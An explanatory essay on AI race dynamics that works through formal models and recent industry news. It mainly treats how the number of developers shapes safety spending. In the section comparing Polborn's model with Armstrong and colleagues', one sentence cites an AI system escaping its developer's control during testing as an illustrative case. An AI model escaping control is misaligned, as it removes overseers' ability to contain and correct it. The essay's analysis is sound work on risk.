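# How the number of AI projects affects competitive pressure when their methods are unknown

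## What can a developer know about its rivals?

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all trying to build it, and newer companies keep joining them. Each has to decide how fast to develop its systems and how much effort to put into making them safe, which includes testing them before release, protecting them from misuse and checking that they behave as their designers intend. Competition affects both decisions. A company that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to skip a test it would have run without competitors. Researchers have worried about such an "AI race" for more than a decade.

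A developer rarely has a full view of its rivals, though. It can often count them, because companies announce themselves, while having little idea what they are building or whether it works. Whether the count alone changes what the developer does is a narrower question than whether competition matters, and answering it requires being clear about who knows what.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Call an organisation, or a unit of one, a project if it is trying to build advanced AI and could plausibly finish first or near the front. A developer running one project may or may not know:

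- how many other projects exist;
- how far along each of them is;
- which technical approach each one uses, meaning the methods, designs and research bets by which it hopes to succeed;
- how capable it is itself, where capability means how able a project is to build advanced AI quickly, apart from any speed it gains by taking risks.

A company can be unsure even of its own capability. A research idea can look promising in small experiments and then disappoint with a hundred times the computing power, and the company finds out only by paying for the larger run.

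The number of projects is the easiest of these to learn from outside, because advanced AI takes money, chips and people, which are hard to acquire in secret. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, left in August 2026 to start a company called Discovery Loop. Its existence was soon public, along with its $1.2 billion in initial funding, lead investors and headcount of 43, as UA.News reported in *Jeff Dean’s AI startup raises $1.2 billion*. Discovery Loop also said that its AI agents had run more than 5,000 automated cycles of improvement on its models and infrastructure. That figure is of little use to a competitor because it doesn't show how much the models improved.

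Technical approaches are harder to see, for a reason that Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, took from the economics of innovation. Other companies can use an idea about algorithms at little cost once it is public, and a firm with no monopoly over its ideas has trouble collecting their value. A developer that publishes its method therefore hands competitors something they can use. A developer that announces its existence gives away much less. There is pressure the other way too: good researchers like to publish because it shows off their skill, and people who change jobs carry ideas with them. Bostrom could still describe most leading developers of 2016 as fairly open. The newer companies are a mixed lot. Of 29 young research companies that The Economist counted, only slightly more than half had published any code, according to Singh, in *What are AI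 neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

A developer can see some of its rivals' progress by testing any released models it can access, but it can't test models they keep to themselves. Rivals can also disclose how far they have got without explaining how. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower scores are better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was being open about its own progress in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, Asianet Newsable reported in *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. OpenAI also asked other developers to publish the same kind of figures, the blogger thezvi noted in *AI #196*. A rival would learn something about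 OpenAI's position from such figures, but rather little about its technical approach.

### A company with a public goal and an undisclosed method

One of the clearest examples is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), whose website states the company's goal but does not describe a method. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks. It promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead of them.

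Rivals can track a developer's funding fairly well. Singh, again relying on The Economist, puts SSI's total reported funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 27 July that SSI would increase its computing power by an order of magnitude, and that Nvidia had invested after "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". SSI's staff grew from about 20 in early 2025 to more than 50 by August 2026, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*.

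Almost nothing is public about SSI's research itself. SSI had released no notable models or papers when SiliconANGLE (2026) covered the Nvidia deal. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, also written after the deal, lists what remained officially unknown: the state of the project, the design of the system, how SSI was training it and when it would be ready. Sutskever has given a few hints. He told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb", according to the Wall Street Journal report that JNS relayed. In a November 2025 interview, he argued that today's models generalise far worse than people do and that AI was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 recalled in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). A competitor could reasonably infer that SSI is not just building a larger version of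 existing systems, but could not infer what it is building instead.

In August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said the company planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at another of its investors, then wrote that he had been given access to an unnamed model and that it would be the year's most important release. Globes reported speculation that SSI's system could update itself while reading a document. SSI confirmed none of this. Singh's article of 22 October covers SSI's goal and funding but mentions no released model, and no launch seems to have been reported by early December.

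SSI's silence is hard to interpret because, according to JNS, the company had said it would release no products until it had built superintelligence. Under that policy, a stuck project would look much like a nearly finished one. Xataka reasons that Nvidia would not have invested so much without good reason to think the work was promising. That is some evidence, but Nvidia also sells the chips SSI needs, and Globes expects SSI's chip purchases to repay the investment. Sutskever said SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up", which suggests that SSI too will learn how capable it is only after using the new computers.

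Some outsiders know more than others about a developer's work. Nvidia has seen some of SSI's research. Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google builds competing models, has also invested in SSI, according to the single source behind Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, though investors don't necessarily get to see a laboratory's work. Projects can also be hard to count. SSI discouraged its staff from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles, and outsiders might miss a smaller project that has a rich parent company and doesn't need to raise money.

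### How a race can reduce testing

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the usual argument that competition harms safety. A company that was certain to be first would invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile. Speed becomes more valuable when several companies are developing similar systems and each prefers first place to second and second to third. If one company cuts its safety work to go faster, it improves its own expected place and worsens the others', which gives them a reason to cut as well.

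An invented example with two equally able developers makes the reasoning easier to check. The winner gets 100 points and the loser nothing. Each developer chooses a safety level, which is the share of possible precautions it takes, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Full testing is a safety level of 1 and carries no risk. Reduced testing is a safety level of 0.7, and a winner that has reduced its testing has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. If the two make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one reduces its testing, it wins 70% of the time. The expected points for a developer are then:

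| | Rival tests fully | Rival reduces testing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 50 | 30 |
| Developer reduces testing | 49 | 35 |

The developer does best by matching its rival's choice, though if the rival tests fully, testing fully is only slightly better than reducing testing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Leaving aside strategies that involve choosing at random, this example has two, one in which both developers test fully and one in which both reduce testing. Both developers would prefer the first, which gives them 50 points each and no disaster.

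The two developers may not both test fully, because each has to guess what the other will do. Let $q$ be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival testing fully. Full testing is then worth $50q + 30(1-q)$ points and reduced testing $49q + 35(1-q)$, so full testing is better only if $q$ is above 5/6. A developer that sees more than a one-in-six chance of its rival reducing testing will therefore preemptively reduce its own. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 35 points and the world faces a 30% chance of disaster.

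Competitive pressure is the gain that a project expects from moving faster or spending less on safety because it has rivals. For example, a developer with no rivals would lower its expected winnings from 100 points to 70 by reducing its testing. If the same developer expected a rival to reduce testing, reducing its own would raise its expected winnings by 5 points.

These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the only developer to cut testing won 80% of the time instead of 70%, cutting would be the better choice whatever the rival did, which is closer to the race Askell and colleagues describe. If a developer valued a safe win by its rival at 40 points instead of nothing, it would do best to test fully in every case. The results also depend on coming first being worth something. Askell and colleagues concede that later entrants can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and they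 say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios, where being first carries at least a moderate advantage.

The example also leaves out any lead, the distance in time or capability between the front project and the next one. Bostrom imagines a safety method that takes six months to design and install after the rest of the system works. A project with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, whereas one with a two-month lead might lose its place to a less careful team. A developer that does not know how far along its rivals are can't tell which of these positions it is in. It still has to choose, and Askell and colleagues note that a race to the bottom does not require full information, because companies can act on what they expect of each other. (The best-known formal model of an AI race, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, varies what teams know about their own capability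 and everyone else's.)

### Learning of a rival and gaining one

Suppose a developer believes it faces four rivals and knows nothing about their methods. It then comes to believe it faces eight, while its capability, its budget, the value of winning, its beliefs about a typical rival, and the rivals that actually exist all stay the same. What does it now do differently?

The number of rivals can also affect how likely a developer thinks it is that at least one of them is ahead. Suppose it thinks that each rival has a 10% chance of being ahead, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is ahead is then about 34% with four rivals and 57% with eight. Learning that it has eight rivals rather than four therefore gives the developer reason to think its position is worse, even if it learns nothing about any particular project. The size of this effect depends on the rivals' technical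 approaches. If they all relied on the same approach, and so would succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one was ahead would stay at 10% however many there were. A developer that doesn't know its rivals' methods doesn't know which calculation applies, or whether the true figure lies somewhere between the two.

Bostrom argues that if enough teams compete near the front, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and that a larger group has more trouble agreeing to hold back. A careless newcomer is dangerous even if no one else knows it exists. A newcomer may also weaken the projects its people came from. When Discovery Loop launched, for example, Dean took the well-known researchers Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le with him from Google.

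If a project forms in secret, the true number of projects rises and the risk to the world may grow, but rivals cannot react. If rivals learn of a project that has existed for two years, only the number of projects they believe exist rises. This isolates the effect of the believed number, as would a false rumour of a new project. An ordinary launch raises both numbers at once, so a study that compares developers' behaviour before and after a launch cannot separate the two effects without further evidence.

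News about rivals also tends to combine evidence of how many there are with other information. When Nvidia announced its investment in SSI in July 2026, other developers already knew that SSI existed, so they had no reason to raise their count of projects. But they learned that SSI would soon have about ten times the computing power, and that a well-informed company had looked at the research and decided to fund more of it. A developer that sped up its work that week would have been responding to how close SSI might be to success.

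## How does the number of teams change safety in the first AI race model?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of a race to AI, built at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford University. Researchers can change the number of teams in the model and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with real companies. The model is simple enough to check every result with a calculator.

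### How the race works

The model has $n$ teams, each trying to build the first AI. A team's capability $c$ is a random number between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Each team picks a safety level $s$ from 0 to 1. Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A given safety level therefore lowers every team's score by the same amount, however capable the team is.

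The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level $s$. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is that team's enmity, meaning how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team with $e=0$ doesn't mind who wins, while a team with $e=1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

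The larger $\mu$ is, the more capability counts relative to recklessness. If $\mu = 1$, a team with zero capability that takes no precautions ties with a team of maximum capability that takes every precaution. If $\mu = 4$, a team of maximum capability can take every precaution and still beat any team with a capability below 3.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium. They suggest that teams might reach it in practice as each lowers its safety a little at a time in response to the others. They solve the model three times, changing only what the teams know about capability.

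### When nobody knows any capability

In one version of the model, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues argue in a footnote that organisations know their own resources and knowledge but not how hard AI is or which routes are likely to lead to it, so they are in effect ignorant of their own capability. This version is the closest to the situation of a developer that knows how many rivals it has but not what methods they use. It probably fits today's developers less well than it fitted those of 2013, because they can now test their own models. But they still can't tell from a good test score whether their approach will get to advanced AI before someone else's does.

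Since no team knows anything the others don't, they all choose the same $s$ and each wins with probability $1/n$. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ while the others keep theirs at $s$.

The team's chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Surprisingly, this increase does not depend on $n$, because two effects cancel. The best two scores are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in a fraction $n\varepsilon/\mu$ of races, so close finishes become more common with more teams, but any given team is the runner-up in only $1/n$ of those races. Turning a loss into a win is worth $s - s(1-e) = se$, so the expected gain is $\varepsilon se/\mu$.

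The cut also has a cost. With probability $1/n$ the team was going to win anyway, and its AI is now more likely by $\varepsilon$ to end in disaster. The expected loss is $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If $\mu/(en)$ comes to more than 1, the teams choose $s=1$. The risk of disaster is $1-s$.

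So extra rivals lower a team's expected loss from a given cut in safety, without making the cut more rewarding. A team that expects to win one race in ten gives less weight to what its own AI would do than a team that expects to win one in two.

The formula contains $e$ and $n$ only as a product, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 behave exactly like two teams with an enmity of 1. If enmity is zero, even a thousand teams all take every precaution. We can therefore infer little about safety from the number of teams unless we know roughly how much each developer minds losing to the others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. In the paper's calculations, the pledge acts as a reduction in enmity, so one that halved enmity would cancel the effect of doubling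 the number of teams.

Adding a team can leave the risk unchanged in this version, so Armstrong and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they say that adding teams "strictly increases the dangers". With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, the formula gives full safety for any number of teams up to eight. A ninth team raises the risk to 11%, and a tenth raises it to 20%.

### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

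Suppose each team now knows its own capability $x$ but nobody else's. More capable teams can afford to be more careful, so the safety level becomes a function $s(x)$. A team wins if all $n-1$ others have lower capability, which happens with probability $(x/\mu)^{n-1}$. Balancing the gain from a small cut against its cost, as before, gives the condition

$$s(x)\,e(n-1) = x\,\bigl(1-s'(x)\bigr),$$

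where $s'(x)$ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is $s(x) = x/k$, with $k = 1 + e(n-1)$. Teams with a capability of $k$ or more take every precaution. Averaging over the winner's possible capabilities gives the overall risk:

$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{n\mu}{(n+1)k} & \text{if } \mu < k,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{n+1}\left(\dfrac{k}{\mu}\right)^{n} & \text{if } \mu \ge k.\end{cases}$$

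When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, and all that matters is its lead over the next one. Call the lead $\Delta$. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety just below $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's safety level, so winning would be worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. Staying behind is worth $s(1-e)$. The two are equal when $s = \Delta/e$, so the leader can be that careful without tempting the runner-up to overtake. A leader with $\Delta \ge e$ takes every precaution. The overall risk, for which Bova and colleagues print the same formula, is

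$$\text{risk} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} & \text{if } \mu < e,\\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{\mu}{e(n+1)} + \dfrac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^{n}} & \text{if } \mu \ge e.\end{cases}$$

In this model, the number of teams affects safety only by changing the leader's lead. The average lead is $\mu/(n+1)$, which shrinks as teams are added because more of them share the same range of capability. With $\mu = 4$ and $e = 0.5$, the leader needs a lead of 0.5 to be fully safe. The chance that its lead is smaller than this is 23% with two teams and 49% with five.

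These are the risks of disaster that the formulas give:

| | Teams | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu=1$, $e=1$ | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| $\mu=4$, $e=0.5$ | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| | 4 | 0% | 3.1% | 22% |
| | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |
| | 7 | 0% | 12.5% | 34% |
| | 10 | 20% | 34% | 44% |

Armstrong and colleagues drew most attention to the comparison across the columns, which shows that the race is safest when nobody knows any capability. Comparing down the columns shows the effect of the number of teams. When recklessness counts for a lot and enmity is at its maximum, adding teams raises the risk whatever the teams know. When skill counts for more and enmity is moderate, going from two teams to five has no effect on the risk if nobody knows any capability, more than doubles it if every team knows all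 the capabilities, and slightly lowers it if each team knows only its own.

### Why extra teams can make the race safer

Armstrong and colleagues partly explain the fall in risk in a footnote. When each team knows only its own capability, only teams with low capability take risks, and the winner is less likely to have low capability when there are more teams. The footnote leaves out that $k$, the capability at which a team stops taking risks, rises with the number of teams. At $e = 0.5$, $k$ is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five.

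With $\mu = 4$, the winner falls below the threshold, and so takes some risk, in 14% of two-team races and 24% of five-team races. But the risk is usually smaller with five teams, because the best of five teams below the threshold tends to be close to it and so takes most precautions. On average, such a winner runs a one-in-six chance of disaster, compared with one in three for the best of two. Multiplying these chances by how often the winner falls below the threshold gives an overall chance of disaster of 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

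The risk is lowest at about four teams, then climbs quickly as the threshold approaches $\mu$. With seven teams, even the most capable team possible is only just fully safe. Splitting one large project into several would therefore be a poor safety measure even in this version of the model, unless one had very good estimates of $\mu$ and $e$. Armstrong and colleagues also think it would be useful only in very specific situations, and they add that the new teams would have to forget each other's capabilities.

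### Which assumptions produce these results?

The effect of the number of teams depends on the assumption that capability is spread evenly. Suppose capability instead follows an exponential distribution with mean $m$, which has no maximum and makes higher values steadily rarer. If nobody knows any team's capability, lowering safety by $\varepsilon$ now raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/(mn)$. The expected loss is still $\varepsilon/n$, so $n$ cancels and every team chooses $s = m/e$, up to a limit of 1. The number of teams also has no effect when everyone knows every team's capability, because the leader's average lead is $m$ for any number of teams.

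In these two versions of the original model, an extra team is dangerous because capability has a ceiling, and with more teams, the best ones tend to be closer to that ceiling and to each other. If the best developers are instead far apart, with a few well ahead of the rest, adding more may have little effect. Which case describes AI developers is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by counting them.

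The model also gives every team the same enmity and draws every team's capability from the same range. A newcomer therefore has the same prospects as any other team and takes no capability from the others, unlike Jeff Dean's company, which launched with researchers from Google. A newcomer also can't be unusually careless, because the teams differ only in capability. The model therefore leaves out Bostrom's separate worry about large numbers, that a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to go ahead without safeguards.

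In the model, safety only slows a team down and, if that team wins, makes its AI less dangerous. The model can easily include the rewards from customers, courts and regulators that Askell and colleagues describe, which offset some of the delay. If a unit of safety reduces a team's speed by a net $d$ units instead of one, the safety level when no team knows any team's capability becomes $s = \mu/(den)$. Halving $d$ then has the same effect as halving the number of teams. If the rewards for a precaution fully offset the delay, a team takes it however many rivals it has.

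Each team also chooses its safety level only once. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion where Armstrong answered questions about the paper, objected that a laboratory may change its safety work radically over time, especially if its leaders come to believe that their current work could cause a catastrophe. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously after seeing what the other has done. It finds that if the risk is high enough, the firms can hold each other to a slower pace without outside enforcement, but it doesn't show whether this would also work with more than two firms.

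The model takes the number of teams as given, so no team can decide that the race isn't worth entering. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models a winner-takes-all race in which teams have to invest in research to compete, and only the most competitive ones take part. The number of teams then depends partly on how hard the race is, so a small field might be a sign of intense competition rather than a cause of weak competition.

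In the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made their practical advice conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

### Do later models agree about the number?

Several later models also have developers choose once and for all, and some vary the number of developers. In one of these, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), another name for advanced AI. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to be first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives.

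Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. When there are more firms than this, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer when the number of firms is below the critical number and more dangerous when it is above.

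This supports the original model's claim that races with more teams are more dangerous. However, Armstrong and colleagues add a team without taking anything from the others, whereas here an extra firm leaves every firm with a smaller share of the pool. Part of the added danger might therefore come from firms being smaller rather than from there being more of them.

A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In this model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if any player loosens them beyond some unknown limit. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and those with more powerful technologies are more likely to win. Polborn finds that two competitors are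 the worst case and that additional ones reduce recklessness.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI is dangerous. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has little reason to worry about its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, the loosest player endangers everyone whether or not it wins. With more rivals, a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins but still creates almost as much risk, so each player has more reason to hold back. Polborn's assumption seems closer to the case of an AI system that escapes its developer's control during testing, and that of Armstrong and colleagues to the case of a system that becomes dangerous only after a company has won the race and deployed it widely.

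Polborn's equilibrium condition also implies that a third player reduces the pressure only if the gain from winning instead of losing is smaller than the harm of a catastrophe. If the gain were eight times as large as the harm, the pressure would be greatest with four players. In Polborn's model, everyone being as reckless as possible is an equilibrium for any number of players, so even when extra rivals make restraint easier to sustain, they don't guarantee it. Polborn also lets players differ, and finds that the one keenest to win determines how much restraint all of them can sustain. A new rival keener than the rest could therefore undo the benefit of having more players.

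*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each choose a constant share of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable, while the share used for safety stays at 5%. With two laboratories, each chooses 11%. With three, each chooses 50%, and with four or more, each chooses 95%, the maximum. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan took the 75% from an illustrative scenario and set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would choose 50%, so these figures are not forecasts.

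Those figures assume that the total danger at a given research share stays the same as laboratories join, so each laboratory accounts for less of it. Gan also tries assuming that every laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. The reward for racing then peaks at three laboratories, so adding more can reduce the pressure on each developer, and each may slow down. The total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one laboratory to five, because there are more sources of danger.

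*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries deciding whether to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, but it doesn't show how adding teams changes safety because it has only two players and leaves larger numbers to future work.

### Everyone in the model knows how many teams there are

Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about capability, but every team knows $n$ in all three versions. Comparing five teams with nine therefore compares two separate races, in each of which every team knew the number from the start. We would need further assumptions about the other teams to infer from this comparison what a developer would do on learning that it had eight rivals instead of four.

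In the version where nobody knows any team's capability, with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the safety level is 0.40 in a race of five teams and 0.22 in a race of nine. If all nine teams wrongly believed that there were five, they would choose 0.40, and the risk of disaster would be 60%, the same as in a race of five. In this version, the true number of teams affects the risk only through what the teams believe that number to be.

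Suppose one of the nine teams discovers how many teams there really are while the others keep choosing 0.40. Its best choice is then about 0.31. It would go down to 0.22 only if the other teams had found out too and it expected them to cut their own safety in response. So about half of the fall from 0.40 to 0.22 is a response to the extra rivals, and the rest is a response to how the other teams will behave once they also know. The model doesn't cover a developer that is unsure how many rivals it has.

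## Do more rivals make each developer push harder or hold back?

In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a team can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. A real developer can also speed up by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. Economists have studied this kind of competition since the 1960s. In some of their models an extra rival makes each competitor spend more, and in others it makes each spend less.

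### A contest that works like a raffle

In economics, a contest is a competition in which each player spends effort it cannot recover for a chance at a prize. In the Tullock contest, a standard version, a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, just as buying 30 of the 100 tickets in a raffle gives a 30% chance of winning.

Call the prize $V$, a player's own spending $x$ and its rivals' combined spending $Y$. The player's expected profit is

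$$\frac{Vx}{x+Y} - x.$$

One more unit of spending adds $VY/(x+Y)^2$ to its expected winnings and costs 1, so the player keeps spending until the two are equal. If all $n$ players are alike, then $Y = (n-1)x$, and each spends $V(n-1)/n^2$. Together they spend $V(n-1)/n$. Hinnosaar (2016), in *Optimal sequential contests*, derives the same result for a prize of 1. With a prize of 120, it gives:

| Players | Each spends | All spend together | Expected profit of each |
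|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 80 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 96 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 11.9 | 106.7 | 1.5 |

The first rival changes a developer's spending the most. A lone developer can win with almost no effort, but one rival makes it spend a quarter of the prize. Each additional rival makes every developer spend less. A developer that faced eight rivals instead of four would spend 38% less, although the industry as a whole would spend 11% more.

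Spending rises and then falls because of how a player responds to its rivals. If the prize is $V$ and the rivals spend $Y$ in total, the player's best choice is to spend $\sqrt{VY} - Y$. This is highest when the rivals' total is a quarter of the prize, or 30 in this example. Until that point, a player does best to spend more when its rivals do. Beyond it, the player does best to spend less, because its rivals are spending so much that a little more of its own spending barely improves its chances. With two equal players, each is already at the peak, so any further rival makes them spend less.

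These figures assume that everyone knows the number of players and chooses without seeing what the others spend. Hinnosaar also studies players who choose in turn, each seeing the total spent so far. Early players then spend more to discourage later ones, and five players choosing in turn spend more in total than 24 choosing at once. Seeing rivals' efforts can therefore affect total spending more than a large change in the number of rivals.

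### When do developers pay for their research?

A patent race is a contest to be the first to make an invention. In *Market structure and innovation*, Loury (1979) models a race between identical firms. A firm that spends more is more likely to succeed at any given moment, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that each firm spends less when there are more firms, though the invention still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, reworked the model and found that each firm spends more when it has more rivals.

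The two models give different results because the firms pay for research at different times. In Loury's model, each firm commits its whole research budget at the start. In Lee and Wilde's, each firm pays a fixed sum at the start and then a running cost until one of the firms succeeds.

For an invented example, take a prize of 120 and ignore interest and the fixed sum. Suppose that a firm has to quadruple its spending to halve its average wait for success, and that spending 8 gives it an average wait of five years. The two models then give:

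| | Two firms | Six firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms pay at the start** | | |
| Each firm's budget | 15 | 8.3 |
| Average wait for the invention | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |
| **Firms pay until someone succeeds** | | |
| Each firm's spending per year | 8 | 14.9 |
| Average wait for the invention | 2.5 years | 0.6 years |
| Each firm's average total bill | 20 | 9.1 |

When firms pay for research at the start, extra rivals lower each firm's chance of winning without making research any cheaper, so each firm buys less of it. When firms pay as they go, a firm that doesn't succeed today is still in the race tomorrow, but more rivals make staying in the race less valuable. With two firms, still being in the race is worth 40 on average, so succeeding today gains a firm 80. With six firms, it is worth only 11, so succeeding today gains 109. Each firm therefore spends almost twice as much per year with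 six firms as with two, but less than half as much in total, because the race ends much sooner.

AI developers pay both upfront and running costs. A company that has built a data centre can't recover the cost if a rival wins, whereas one that rents computing power by the month can stop paying. According to these models, news of extra rivals would make a developer with mostly running costs work faster, and might lead one that had not yet ordered its data centre to order a smaller one.

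Neither model lets a firm build up a lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that in such models, past research doesn't affect a firm's current chance of success. If firms can pull ahead, a follower won't compete unless it has a way to jump past the leader, so an extra rival stuck behind may have no effect. Both models also end when one firm succeeds. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead of competitors, in which developers would have reason to hurry as long as the gaps between them stayed small.

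*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) surveys the theory and evidence on how competition affects innovation, and it also finds no prediction that holds in all market and technological conditions. Much depends on whether a firm can stop others from using its invention. If it can, competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate, partly because a monopolist's new technology replaces profits it was already making, while a competitive firm has less profit to replace. If rivals can independently discover and use the same invention, each one's share of the benefit is likely to shrink as their number grows, which weakens the incentive.

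Ideas in AI are hard to own, so a crowded field would probably discourage each developer. But a developer might believe that the first advanced AI will give its owner a lasting hold on the market. More competition could then make it try harder, because it would expect the winner to get something close to an exclusive right. Gilbert found some evidence that new products do better in competitive markets, but few of the studies accounted for the conditions that matter in the theory.

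### How luck can reverse the effect

Luck can decide whether a research programme succeeds. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* (List, van Soest and colleagues, 2020) models contests in which winning depends on both effort and luck. It shows that each contestant's effort rises with the number of contestants if very good luck is common, and falls if it is rare.

Extra effort changes the result only when a developer is almost level with its best rival. The best of many rivals has usually been very lucky, so a developer needs similar luck to be level with it. If such luck is common, many finishes are close enough for effort to decide, but if it is rare, the winner is usually so far ahead that a little more effort would not have helped anyone else.

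Ryvkin and Drugov (2017), in *Tournaments*, give a general formula that shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a contestant's result is its effort plus a random number between 0 and 1, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. If the likelihood of each number rises steadily from 0 to 1, each contestant exerts 36% more effort with six contestants than with two. If the likelihood falls steadily instead, each exerts 45% less. If all numbers are equally likely, the number of contestants makes no difference. Ryvkin and Drugov also show that when the random number clusters around a single value, effort can rise as contestants are added, up to some number, and then fall.

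The laboratory and field experiments in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* both substantially supported the theory. This is a reason to take luck seriously, but a developer would still have to know how luck affects results in its own field. If most sensible approaches to advanced AI work about equally well, the best developers will finish close together and extra rivals should make each one push harder, but if success needs a rare breakthrough, extra rivals should make each one hold back. A developer that does not know its rivals' methods will have trouble telling which case applies.

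A developer facing four new rivals could order fewer chips and also run fewer safety tests. It pays for its chips whether it wins or loses, so a lower chance of winning can discourage it from buying them. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, $s = \mu/(en)$, a developer with more rivals also loses less by skipping a precaution.

### Will every team hold back?

The competitors in these models are all alike, but real developers differ in how much risk they will accept. Bostrom therefore worries that a large pool of developers will include a team willing to go ahead without safeguards.

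Suppose each of $n$ teams holds back with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all of them hold back is $p^n$. If $p$ is 0.95, this chance is 77% with five teams, 63% with nine and 36% with twenty, so the risk that at least one team does not hold back can be considerable even when each is very cautious.

The formula $p^n$ assumes that teams decide independently, which is unlikely for companies that read the same research and obey many of the same laws. Suppose that half the time an alarming accident persuades every team to hold back, and that otherwise each team independently holds back with probability 0.9. Any given team still holds back 95% of the time, but the chance that all twenty do is 56% instead of 36%, because they tend to be careful at the same time. The formula therefore overstates the danger that some team won't hold back if teams mostly respond to the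 same warnings.

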